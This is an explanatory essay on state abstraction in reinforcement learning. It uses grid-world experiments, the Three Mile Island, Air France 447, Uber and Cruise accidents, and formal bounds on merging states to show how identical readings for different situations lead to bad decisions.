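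PPO lost a distinction it had already learned. In the Frozen T-Maze, the researchers changed the colour in the agent's stored observations and measured how much its choice of action changed. After 10,000 steps, the colour strongly affected the choice near the goals. By 100,000 steps, this effect had disappeared, and the colour mattered mainly at the start of the maze.

DQN's advantage depended on varied experience. It did well in the Frozen T-Maze when it stored 100,000 experiences, but its performance fell when it kept only the latest 10,000. Choosing a random action 10% of the time restored its performance even with the smaller store. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented the decline in the Frozen T-Maze, but random noise was not enough in Key2Door.

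Suau later calculated how the problem grows in a version of Key2Door where the agent can see whether it has the key. When the agent moves randomly, it has the key on 83.2% of its visits to location 6, near the door. When it chooses the best action 90% of the time, the figure is 99.9%. Moving right from there is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it, so a learner that ignores the key would value the move at 0.832 at first and at 0.999 later. This estimate is wrong when the agent lacks the key, but the visits without the key that could correct it become rarer as the policy improves.

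Suau proposes using the advantage, which is an action's value in the full state minus the average value for the summary. Under random movement, going right at location 6 has an advantage of 0.305 with the key and −0.695 without it. When 90% of actions are the best ones, the advantages are 0.006 and −0.994. The common case, going right with the key, then has almost no effect on learning, while the rare failure without it has a large effect.

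In the same three worlds, agents trained on advantages performed well when they were off their usual paths, while agents trained on raw values performed poorly. PPO normally uses advantages too, but most versions rescale them within each batch of data. Suau suggests that this rescaling explains the earlier failures, and it did remove the benefit in a test on Key2Door. The method needs value estimates based partly on actual outcomes in the full state, and it cannot learn from a rare case that never occurs in training. Suau does not guarantee that the method finds the right cues and draws no conclusion about more complex tasks.

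All three worlds were built to expose the problem, so they do not show how common it is. But Suau and colleagues cite earlier signs of it in richer settings. Some agents have scored well on Atari games by memorising sequences of actions, and others have used a game's timer or background clouds as cues. Some simulated walking robots failed when they started in postures that their own policies would not have produced.

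Many agents with memory train on short segments cut from longer runs. *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the missing part of the run may have influenced both the agent's actions and its later rewards. The agent then learns a connection between those actions and rewards that does not hold in general.

Learning to predict rewards can make the problem worse. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a simulated task in which one variable accompanies high rewards but does not cause them. When the researchers broke this correlation, standard agents did badly, and the one that planned with a learned model failed catastrophically. Its policy and its reward predictions both relied on the false cue, so checking one against the other would not have exposed the error.

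A system can also learn misleading cues from the habits of whoever demonstrates the task. In *CUPID* (2025), a physical robot learned from demonstrations to pull a book from a shelf. The demonstrations with a white background mostly showed a horizontal pull, so the robot often pulled horizontally against that background even when another book lay on top, and the top book fell. The robot succeeded in 44% of trials, and in 84% after the researchers identified and removed the demonstrations responsible.

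### Why surprising outcomes may not help

A run that costs 100 when the learner expects 1 should attract attention, and sometimes it does. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which mismatches between predicted and observed motion revealed unexpected forces on a real quadcopter. In the plant, an owner who examines each expensive run separately can discover that a reading of 70 includes a dangerous state and estimate how often it occurs. This is enough to justify a second gauge or a different policy. But the next reading of 70 still looks like all the others, so the operator can't tell from it whether to shut down.

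An agent is surprised only if it takes an action whose results differ between the merged states, so an agent that always shuts the plant down is never surprised. The PPO agents had a similar problem on their usual paths, where the cue they had learned was always right.

The feedback may also merge the same states that the summary merges. If the plant's owner sees only a monthly average cost of 5 per run, they can't tell whether every run cost 5 or one run in twenty cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, so they have no reason to look for a dangerous state.

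In the Tiger problem, the agent's prediction errors come too late to correct its choice of door, and they cancel out. When the agent enters by either door, nothing conflicts with the learned value of 4.5. Once inside, it does half a point better than expected at each step with the treasure and half a point worse with the tiger. Both errors go into the single estimate for "Dark", where they average to zero, and neither changes the values of the doors. To learn from these errors, the agent would have to remember which door it entered.

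The signal that defines success can be ambiguous too. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a task in which an agent moves through water to a goal. The ripples vanish wherever it stops, but in runs where it goes straight to the goal and stops there, calm water always coincides with success. A program that learns a reward from such runs may reward calm water instead of reaching the goal. An agent that then stops in the wrong place still receives a high score, so nothing seems to have gone wrong. In another version, random obstacles sometimes stop the agent elsewhere, which makes the program more likely to learn to distinguish calm water from success.

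Recorded data can hide the cause of an outcome even when it records the outcome correctly. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained programs on recordings of a skilled Atari player, but masked the opponent's position, which the player had used to choose its shots. Without that information, shots to the centre looked more effective than they were. Neither a standard DQN nor a version with memory learned an effective policy, and adding the recordings made learning worse.

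Safety equipment can also corrupt the record. Wang and colleagues consider a safety device that replaces the agent's proposed action with another. If the log pairs the proposed action with the result of the replacement, a learner misjudges what the proposed action does. Suppose the tanks are dangerous on 20% of occasions, and an automatic cut-out shuts the plant down each time, at a cost of 10. If the log lists these occasions as "run", running appears to cost 2 on average. That is correct for the plant with its cut-out. Without it, running costs 20, but a learner trained on the log would still choose running over shutting down, which costs 10.

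## Which accidents followed from different situations giving the same reading?

A nuclear plant, an airliner and two self-driving cars have had serious accidents in which a harmless situation and a dangerous one gave the same reading. Investigators reconstructed all four accidents in enough detail to identify which situations looked the same.

| Accident | Shared reading | Harmless state | Dangerous state | Action taken |
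|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Light shows that a relief valve has no power holding it open | Valve closed | Valve stuck open | Leave the backup valve open |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | High water level in one tank | Cooling system nearly full | Cooling water boiling and leaking away | Cut the supply of water |
| Air France 447, 2009 | No stall warning | Normal flight | Deep stall with very low measured speeds | Keep the nose up |
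| Uber test car, 2018 | An object with no earlier positions | Object stays out of the car's path | Pedestrian crossing into the car's path | Drive on |
| Cruise taxi, 2023 | "Side impact" | Nobody under the car | Pedestrian under the car | Pull over |

The shared reading was a cause of an accident only if the action depended on it and someone who could tell the situations apart would have had reason to act differently. Investigators also found other causes in each case, some of which mattered more than the reading.

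### Three Mile Island, 1979

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped at the Unit 2 reactor on Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The water cooling the reactor core heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), the valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident. It stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, letting cooling water escape.

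The light on the control panel showed whether power was being supplied to open the relief valve, not whether the valve was open. Once the power went off, the light looked the same whether the valve had closed or stuck open. The operators assumed it had closed, so they left open a backup valve that they could have shut to stop the leak. Had the relief valve closed, they would have had no reason to shut the backup.

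The other misleading reading came from the pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that keeps the cooling system under pressure. As long as there is no steam elsewhere in the system, a high water level in this tank means the reactor has plenty of water. But the leak lowered the pressure so far that water in the reactor began to boil between five and six minutes into the accident. The steam pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, so the level there rose while the system as a whole was losing water.

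Two emergency pumps had started automatically and were adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators had been trained to keep the system from filling completely, because a full system makes pressure hard to control and can damage equipment. When they saw the level rise, they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. This would have been sensible in a nearly full system, but here it left much of the core uncovered for long periods, and the cladding failed on about 90% of the fuel rods. The Commission expected the radiation released to have a negligible effect on physical health, but put the cost of the accident at $1 billion or more.

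The water level reading did more harm than the other one. The Commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had kept the flow going, even with the valve stuck open.

The operators at Three Mile Island had another gauge that separated the two states. When a system is overfilling, its pressure rises with its water level, but here the level rose while the pressure fell. George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, told the Commission that he had never seen this combination, because the two readings had "always performed consistently". The operators were in a similar position to the agents in Suau and colleagues' grid worlds, which learned to rely on a cue that held everywhere they normally went.

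Several other signs also pointed to a leak:

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| The drain pipe below the relief valve reached 285 °F; one procedure treated 200 °F as a sign of an open valve | The shift supervisor put it down to heat left over from when the valve had first opened |
| 4:11 a.m.: an alarm signalled high water in the sump of the reactor building | Operators stopped the sump pumps at about 4:39 but did not trace the water to the valve |
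| 4:20 a.m.: instruments counted more neutrons than normal in the core | Nobody recognised this as a sign of steam |
| Shortly after 5 a.m.: the main cooling pumps shook violently because they were pumping steam as well as water | Operators shut them down to protect them |

A valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the drain pipe was often close to 200 °F already. A hot pipe could therefore mean a minor leak, a valve that had just opened and closed, or a valve that was still open. Watching the temperature over time would have helped to tell these apart, since a pipe cools once the steam stops.

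The panel did show the falling pressure, so the operators missed the distinction mainly because they misinterpreted the readings. The Commission blamed much of this on poor preparation. Their simulator could not reproduce the conditions of the accident, and the emergency procedures were confusing. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The control room showed temperature and pressure but did not directly indicate that the combination meant boiling. The Commission concluded that "the fundamental problems are people-related problems and not equipment problems", and by people it meant the plant's managers, suppliers and regulator as well as its operators.

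The same mistake had already happened at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and operators interfered with the emergency pumps. There was no serious harm because the reactor was running at 9% power and someone closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer warned in a memo that the outcome could be much worse at full power, and asked for clear instructions to operators. None had gone out by the time of the accident 13 months later.

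US nuclear regulations adopted after the accident require a direct indication in the control room of whether relief valves are open or closed. They also require an unambiguous sign that the core lacks cooling, such as a meter that shows how close the water is to boiling.

### Air France 447, 2009

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled.

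An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, is too steep and the wings lose lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover. On the A330, a voice calls out "stall" when the angle passes a threshold. The sensors need enough airflow to measure the angle, so the computers reject their readings when all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, and the warning stops. The designers wanted to prevent false alarms, but under this rule the warning is silent both when the angle is safe and when a stall is so deep that the measured speeds have fallen below 60 knots.

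The stall warning stopped after sounding continuously for 54 seconds, just as the captain returned from his rest. The angle of attack was above 40 degrees and the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. Roughly half a minute later, the co-pilot pushed the nose down. The angle decreased, the speed readings became valid again and the warning came back. The warning had therefore stayed silent while the stall got worse and sounded again when the co-pilot did the right thing. BEA concludes that the starts and stops made it harder for the captain to understand what was happening, though it does not claim that the pilots drew the wrong lesson from them.

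The aircraft's stall developed while the warning was sounding, so the later silence could not have caused it. Neither co-pilot mentioned the warning. BEA believes that after it stopped, only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation could perhaps have recovered. The 60-knot rule may have deprived the pilots of that slim chance.

Earlier, the crew may also have confused an approaching stall with excessive speed. An A330 shakes as it approaches a stall, but some of the pilots' training material associated this shaking with flying too fast as well. A pilot who is flying too fast should reduce power, and raising the nose also slows the aircraft, whereas a stalling aircraft needs its nose lowered. The co-pilot's actions did not consistently fit either diagnosis. He applied full power, then cut it to idle, said he had the impression that they "have speed", and tried to extend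 the speedbrakes. BEA considers it possible that he feared excessive speed. If so, his training had merged two states that can be told apart on the A330, where the shaking occurs only near a stall.

The stall warning was also ambiguous. Turbulence at high altitude can trigger it briefly without real danger, and crews in earlier incidents had often doubted it. On flight 447 it sounded briefly twice just after the autopilot disconnected, which may have made the crew less likely to believe the long warning that came later. An alarm for departing from the set altitude also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began.

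The crew could have identified the stall from other instruments. When the captain returned, the nose was pointing up and the engines were close to full power, yet the aircraft was dropping fast. The altitude reading was still usable, since the co-pilot later announced that they were about to reach 10,000 feet. The cockpit did not display the angle of attack, which would have been the most direct evidence of the stall.

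The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. A message that gave the cause could have led the crew to the procedure for unreliable airspeed, which neither co-pilot called for.

Training is a large part of BEA's explanation. The co-pilots had not practised flying by hand at high altitude, and their simulator stall exercises took place at about 10,000 feet, with the warning expected. BEA also criticised the co-pilots' task-sharing and the guidance bars on their displays, which disappeared and then came back with instructions that may have encouraged the nose-up inputs.

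Air France had replaced all the probes of the type involved by 11 June 2009, and later fitted another manufacturer's probes. It also added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed and high-altitude stalls. The BEA recommended that regulators consider an angle-of-attack display and review how the stall warning works at very low speeds. None of the changes the BEA listed as of July 2012 altered the 60-knot rule.

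In May 2026, a Paris appeal court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible", according to Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). Airways reports that the court's reasons included the known risk of probe icing and inadequate pilot training. The ruling reversed a 2023 acquittal, and both companies announced further appeals.

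### The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was not at a crosswalk. The software had detected her nearly six seconds before the impact, according to Rappler's report on the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

During those seconds, the software labelled her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. The NTSB concluded that the system was "unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object".

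An invented example shows why the earlier positions matter. A pedestrian is six metres to the side of a car's path and walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second. A second later she is 4.5 metres away. The two positions show that she will reach the car's path in three more seconds, but the second position alone is equally consistent with her standing still. Driving on is the right response to most objects beside a road. But if the software restarts the track whenever it changes the label it gives her, it can keep treating her as something that will stay out of the way.

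The car's sensors had recorded the information needed to tell these states apart, but the software discarded it. Tempe is therefore a clearer case of a program merging different situations than Three Mile Island, where gauges on the panel still showed the difference. The changing labels would have done less damage if the software had kept the object's tracking history each time the label changed.

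Even so, the merging explains only why the software responded late. The software did not recognise that a collision was coming until 1.2 seconds before impact, and the braking system "was not designed to avoid an imminent collision", according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019). Uber had turned off the Volvo's factory-installed emergency braking while its own system was driving, according to METRO Magazine. The design also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks.

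A human operator sat in the driver's seat and could have braked. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Short, 2019).

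Uber went back to two operators per car, gave them more training and enabled automatic emergency stops. It also improved the tracking of pedestrians and cyclists. Its revised software keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's label changes, which removes the fault that had made the software treat a crossing pedestrian like a stationary object.

### The Cruise taxi in San Francisco, 2023

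On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned mainly by General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her with a left wheel and stopped. It then moved forward again with her underneath.

Much of the public evidence comes from an investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical review by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) notes that its report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. This matters more for judging corporate responsibility than for establishing how the car moved, on which Exponent's findings were unfavourable to Cruise.

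According to Carrier Management (2024), most of the woman's body was out of view of the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The software classified the frontal collision as a side impact, and the car began to pull over. Pulling over gets a damaged car out of traffic after an ordinary side impact, but the woman was trapped underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour. Fortune (2024) reports that she suffered severe injuries.

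The car had at least two sources of evidence that could have distinguished these states. One was a wide-angle camera on its left side, which showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track them, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*. Exponent found no fault in the sensors.

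The other was the taxi's recent history. Its sensors had detected the first car hitting the pedestrian, just before she landed in front of the taxi and disappeared from the lidar's view. A program that tracked hidden objects would have assigned a high probability to her being under the taxi or right beside it. Exponent judged that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact, which would have been reason enough to check before moving.

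As in the two-tank plant, a small probability of danger was enough to justify the cautious action. If dragging a person is, say, 1,000 times as bad as waiting in the lane, the car should move only when the probability that someone is underneath is below one in a thousand. The label "side impact" left out the remaining uncertainty, so the part of the software that decided what to do next could not account for it.

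The manoeuvre was pointless as well as dangerous, because the taxi was already in the lane next to the kerb. The software had also got the taxi's location wrong. With the right location, it might have had no reason to move, even after misclassifying the collision.

In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars for a software update. GM told regulators that the cars would now stay where they were in similar cases (Krisher, 2023). The software does not need to work out whether anyone is underneath, because staying still is acceptable either way, while moving is disastrous if someone is there. A stationary car can still block traffic or be in danger from other vehicles, so choosing a fallback action is still a design problem. Cruise later said it had also updated its software to address the underlying faults.

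Early on, Cruise told some regulators that the car had stopped after hitting the woman but left out that it had then dragged her, according to Fortune. That account would also have fit a crash in which the car never moved again. The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October and said the video Cruise had played for it showed only part of the event, according to Luu's condensed version of the investigation.

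## Which distinctions can a summary safely leave out?

For a single decision, a summary can leave out any difference between states that share a best action. For example, if a Cruise taxi will stay where it is either way, the summary can leave out whether anyone is under it. An agent that makes a series of decisions needs a stricter rule, because it also has to judge how good it is to end up in a group of states that share a summary.

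### What coarse summaries save

Suppose a program controls the two-tank plant and reads each temperature to the nearest degree, from 0 to 199, which gives 40,000 possible pairs. If it needs ten trial runs at each pair to estimate the cost of running, it needs 400,000 runs. If the cost depends only on whether the tanks are more than 30 degrees apart, a summary that shows just this has two cells, and 20 runs are enough. With ten tanks there are about 10²³ combinations of temperatures, but a summary that shows only whether the largest gap between tanks is more than 30 degrees still has two cells.

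Planning also takes less computation when a summary has fewer cells. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, point out that the number of states a robot must consider grows exponentially with the number of objects it handles, so even a planning method whose running time is polynomial in the number of states can be too slow. Majeed and Hutter (2018), in *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes*, add that the same experience supplies more data about each cell when there are fewer of them.

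Coarse summaries can also help an agent generalise. In Mustakim and Lehnert's game of hot and cold, the agent could search an endless grid because it remembered only a direction, one of eight possible. Extra detail can hurt when data are scarce. In Meng and colleagues' simulation, the estimator that tracked the spread of outcomes did worse than the one that ignored it, although knowing the exact spread would have helped.

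These savings don't help if the summary removes something the agent needs. Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) warn in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* that an agent may then become unable to represent high-value policies.

### Five kinds of state abstraction

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five kinds of state abstraction by what merged states must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates what each kind guarantees. In planning, the agent calculates the best policy for a model of the summarised problem, in which each cell has the average rewards and transition probabilities of its states. In learning, the agent has no model and runs Q-learning on the cells it visits.

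| What merged states must share | Result of planning | Result of Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| The reward of every action and its probabilities of leading to each cell | Optimal policy | Settles on an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Optimal policy | Settles on an optimal policy |
| The value of every action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Optimal policy | Settles on an optimal policy |
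| The best action and its value | Optimal policy | Estimates may never settle unless the agent explores by a fixed policy, but the actions they favour are optimal |
| The best action only | Policy can be suboptimal | Can settle on a suboptimal policy |

Each condition in the table is looser than the one above it and allows more merging. In the plant, the states (70, 70) and (65, 75) meet the third condition because each action costs the same in both. If shutting down cost 20 instead of 10 in (65, 75), running would still be the best action in both states, at a cost of 0. If running also cost 3 in (65, 75), it would still be the best action in both, but its cost would differ.

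Walsh and colleagues show how much each kind of summary can leave out in a small grid world. The state consists of the agent's column and row, a colour and a counter. The agent can raise the colour or the counter at any time, though neither is ever the best move. The penalty for raising the counter is always the same, while the penalty for raising the colour grows as the colour gets higher. A summary that preserves the values of all actions can drop the counter. One that preserves only the best action and its value can drop the colour as well. A summary based on the best action alone also drops the row, and planning with it produces a suboptimal policy.

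### Why sharing a best action is not enough

*A Study of State Aliasing in Structured Prediction with RNNs* (El Asri and Trischler, 2019) reproduces a small maze from McCallum's 1996 thesis that shows how this failure comes about. The agent starts at a junction, facing south. Turning right gives a reward of −0.5 and leads to one dead end, while turning left gives −0.7 and leads to another. In both dead ends the agent faces north and its best action is to go right, which gives a reward of 0.7 in the first and 1 in the second. The best route is left and then right, for a total of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for going right twice.

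Suppose the agent sees only which way it is facing, so the dead ends look the same. It can still follow the best policy, which is to go left when facing south and right when facing north. But a learner that keeps one value v for "north" will not find this policy. It estimates a right turn at the junction to be worth v − 0.5 and a left turn to be worth v − 0.7. The right turn looks better by 0.2 whatever v is, so the learner ends up with a total of 0.2.

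As in the Tiger problem, merging two states leads the agent to choose badly in a third state, even though it recognises that state. The fourth condition in the table would have kept the dead ends separate, because their best actions are worth 0.7 and 1. A learner could also avoid the mistake by comparing the totals for complete routes. Similarly, Walsh and colleagues note that policy search, which compares whole policies by their results, may still work when states share only a best action.

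*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) gives an example in which an action that is better in both of two states looks worse once they are merged. Action α earns ⅙ in state 0 and 1 in state 1, while action β earns 0 and ½, so α is the right choice in both states for an agent that cares only about the next reward. However, α always leads to state 0, and β leads to each state half the time. Always choosing α therefore earns ⅙ per step, while always choosing β earns ¼ on average, and planning with the merged state selects β. Hutter reports that similar examples exist for every discount factor below 1.

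Neural networks can merge McCallum's dead ends even when their input distinguishes them. El Asri and Trischler trained recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next, on a version of the maze that gave them the exact state. They used REINFORCE, a method that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of estimating their values. Of the two types of network they tested, the LSTM ended up with the inferior route in 14 of 50 runs and the GRU in 10. When they changed the rewards so that the dead ends required different actions, the LSTM never failed and the GRU failed four times.

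In one failed run, the network's internal representations of the two dead ends quickly became almost identical. Both dead ends called for the same action, so this training did little to keep the representations apart. The problem was worse when each action was a sequence of two symbols. If the two dead ends had exactly the same best sequences, the network failed in 46 of 50 runs. Encouraging exploration in the single-action GRU cut its failures from 10 to 1.

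### Merging states that are nearly alike

States in real problems rarely agree exactly on anything, so a useful theory has to allow small differences. Abel and colleagues give a bound for merging states whose actions have similar values:

V\*(s) − V^π(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

V\*(s) is the expected total reward from state s under the best policy, with later rewards discounted by γ. V^π(s) is the same total under π, the policy that is optimal for the summarised problem. Two states are merged only if, for every action, the expected discounted total from taking that action and then acting optimally differs by at most ε between them. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

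Averaging over merged states shifts an action's value by up to ε at each step, and the discounted shifts add up to at most ε/(1 − γ). An agent may overrate one action by this much and underrate another by the same amount, so its choice can be up to 2ε/(1 − γ) worse than the best. It may make such a choice at every step, and the discounted losses then add up to the bound of 2ε/(1 − γ)².

| γ | Highest possible total reward | Largest possible loss | The bound is informative only if ε is below |
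|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 200ε | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000ε | 0.005 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,000,000ε | 0.0005 |

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. When the agent looks ten times as far ahead, the bound grows by a factor of 100, while the highest possible total grows only by a factor of ten. The bound describes the worst case, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

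Checking this condition requires the optimal values, which a designer usually doesn't have before solving the problem. Rewards and transition probabilities are easier to compare, but comparing them gives a much weaker guarantee. If merged states differ by at most ε in each reward and transition probability, Abel and colleagues' bound is 2ε(1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where N is the number of original states. For 1,000 states and γ = 0.9, this is about 1.8 million ε, compared with 200ε when the optimal values differ by at most ε.

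Ortner, in *Pseudometrics for State Aggregation in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes*, bounds the loss from merging states when an agent maximises its average reward per step, without a discount factor. If the rewards and transition probabilities of merged states differ by less than ε in total, the loss per step is below 2κε. Here κ is the mixing time, the average number of steps the system needs to reach a state picked at random according to how often each state occurs in the long run. The same small differences can therefore cause a larger loss in a system that moves slowly between its states.

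### Summaries that are not Markov

Hutter proves that an agent does not need a Markov summary, meaning one in which knowing earlier history would not improve predictions made from the present cell. Few summaries meet this standard.

One of Hutter's examples has four states in two cells and no decisions. Take γ = 0.9. Each state in cell 1 is worth 5.26 and each state in cell 0 is worth 4.74. The two states in cell 0 behave differently:

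- The first pays nothing and always leads to cell 1, so it is worth 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74.
- The second pays 0.24 and leads to either cell with equal probability, so it is worth 0.24 + 0.9 × 5.00 = 4.74.

An observer who sees only "cell 0" cannot predict the next cell as well as someone who knows the state. But both possible states have the same value, because the higher immediate reward in one exactly makes up for its worse prospects.

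In the general theorem, each action's value under optimal play must differ by at most ε between any two histories in the same cell. The designer then builds an ordinary Markov decision process on the cells by averaging over the histories in each one, with any weights. The best policy for this process loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in the original problem. Abel and colleagues give the same bound, but here the original problem need not be Markov, and its rules may change over time. Majeed and Hutter extend the result to summaries that merge actions as well as states.

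The dark rooms in the Tiger problem do not meet Hutter's condition. With γ = 0.9, the treasure room is worth 10 and the tiger room is worth 0, so a single value for "Dark" is wrong in both.

Hutter also shows that in any environment, however complex, an agent needs at most (3/(ε′(1 − γ)³))^k cells to lose no more than ε′, where k is the number of actions. If γ = 0.9 and the permitted loss is 1 out of a possible 10, the limit is nine million cells for two actions and more than 10³⁴ for ten.

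Sorting histories into these cells requires knowing their optimal values, and someone who knows those already knows what to do. Hutter concedes this but sees the theorem's practical use in programs that search through many candidate summaries, since they don't have to reject a summary for failing to be Markov. The theorem may also explain why methods such as Q-learning often work on problems that violate their assumptions.

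### What one extra bit should show

A designer with limited space has to choose which distinctions to keep. Suppose the panel in the two-tank plant can show the average temperature and one on/off light.

| What the light shows | Chance of naming the state correctly | Average cost | Information about the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 5 | 0 bits |
| Whether the tanks are at 70 and 70 | 95% | 5 | 1 bit |
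| Whether the tanks are at 40 and 100 | 55% | 0.5 | 0.29 bits |

The light for 70 and 70 separates the two harmless states. An operator who guesses "70 and 70" when it is on and "65 and 75" when it is off is wrong only in the dangerous state, which occurs 5% of the time. No other light lets the operator identify the state more often. But this light is useless for deciding whether to run, because when it is off, the probability of danger is 0.05/0.50 = 0.1, which makes running and shutting down equally good on average.

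With the light for 40 and 100, the operator still can't distinguish between the harmless states, and so can identify the state only 55% of the time. But the operator knows exactly when to shut down, which reduces the average loss to 0.5, the same as when both temperatures are displayed.

A compression program designed to name the state correctly as often as possible will therefore discard the one distinction that matters. A program that instead minimises the squared error in its estimate of each temperature will choose the light for 40 and 100, because those temperatures are far from 70. Its average error with that light is 5.9, compared with 28.1 for the other. It would make the same choice even if 40 and 100 were harmless.

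Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory, formalises this choice. It asks how few bits can describe a source if the average distortion must stay below a limit D:

R(D) = min I(S; Z), subject to E[d(S, Z)] ≤ D

S is the state, Z is the summary, and I(S; Z) is the average information Z provides about S. The designer chooses d, the penalty for representing a state by a given summary. A summary of the plant that incurs no penalty needs an average of 1.23 bits per reading if d penalises naming the wrong state, but only 0.29 bits if d is the avoidable loss from the operator's action.

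*A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, 2020) treats state abstraction as compression, with an adjustable setting that trades the size of the summary against the value of the resulting policy. Abel also requires that the abstraction be efficient for an agent to construct and that it speed up planning or learning.

Economists use a similar calculation in the theory of rational inattention, associated with Christopher Sims. A decision-maker chooses what to observe as well as how to act, and incurs a penalty for each unit of information. In the standard version, the best plan takes action a in state s with probability proportional to p(a)e^(−c(s, a)/λ), where p(a) is how often the plan takes action a overall, c(s, a) is the loss from taking a in s, and λ is the penalty per unit of information.

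If information about the tanks costs 7 per bit, λ is about 10.1. Under the best plan, the operator then shuts the plant down on 99.8% of dangerous occasions and 3% of harmless ones. Whatever the information costs, the operator is just as likely to shut the plant down with the tanks at 70 and 70 as at 65 and 75, because each action costs the same in both cases.

### Why a summary for one goal can fail another

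Suppose an inspector at the same plant has to accept or reject each batch, and a batch is good only if both tanks were at 70. The light for 70 and 70 was useless to the operator, but it lets the inspector judge every batch correctly. With the light for 40 and 100, the inspector's best policy is to accept a batch whenever the light is off, which is wrong 45% of the time.

Neither light is a garbling of the other, so by Blackwell's theorem neither is better for every decision. A summary that has to serve every possible goal must separate all three states. Designers can safely leave out a distinction only if they know something about the goals.

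A program can use a different summary for each part of a task. *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a person who can ignore where the car is while walking from the bedroom to the kitchen, but not when they want to drive. The paper describes conditions under which a program can ignore such facts within one part of a task and still learn an optimal policy.

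Another approach is to keep everything that mattered in earlier tasks. Walsh and colleagues propose solving a sample of tasks, finding the relevant variables in each, and keeping any that were relevant at least once. They acknowledge that the method may drop a variable the agent needs if the sample is small or the new task is unusual.

### Does good control require a model?

Conant and Ashby made a claim about what a controller must contain, whereas the arguments so far concern what a summary may leave out. The title of their 1970 paper states that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system in an acceptable condition, as a thermostat does for a room. They used "model" to mean, roughly, something that behaves like a coarse-grained version of the system.

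Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, explain that the original theorem's proof covers only regulators that are not "unnecessarily complex", so it does not apply to every good regulator, as the original title claims. Researchers in artificial life have also built many agents that perform tasks without any apparent model. In the two-tank plant, an operator who always shuts the plant down prevents every accident without looking at the panel.

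Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem that covers all regulators. An observer decides which combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if there is a non-empty set R of good combinations that the agent and its environment never leave once in it. For each internal state of the agent, the observer lists the environment states that are paired with it in R and treats the list as the agent's belief about its environment.

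The theorem shows that these beliefs change consistently. After each action and sensor reading, the new list contains every environment state still possible given the old list, the action and the reading. The proof applies to systems that move in separate steps and involve no chance.

Since the observer supplies the interpretation, the beliefs can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues compare a doorstop, which has only one internal state and so a "belief" that never changes, with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. Both satisfy the theorem, so the theorem cannot show which distinctions a particular regulator needs. Virgo and colleagues therefore do not follow Conant and Ashby in advising designers always to begin with a model.

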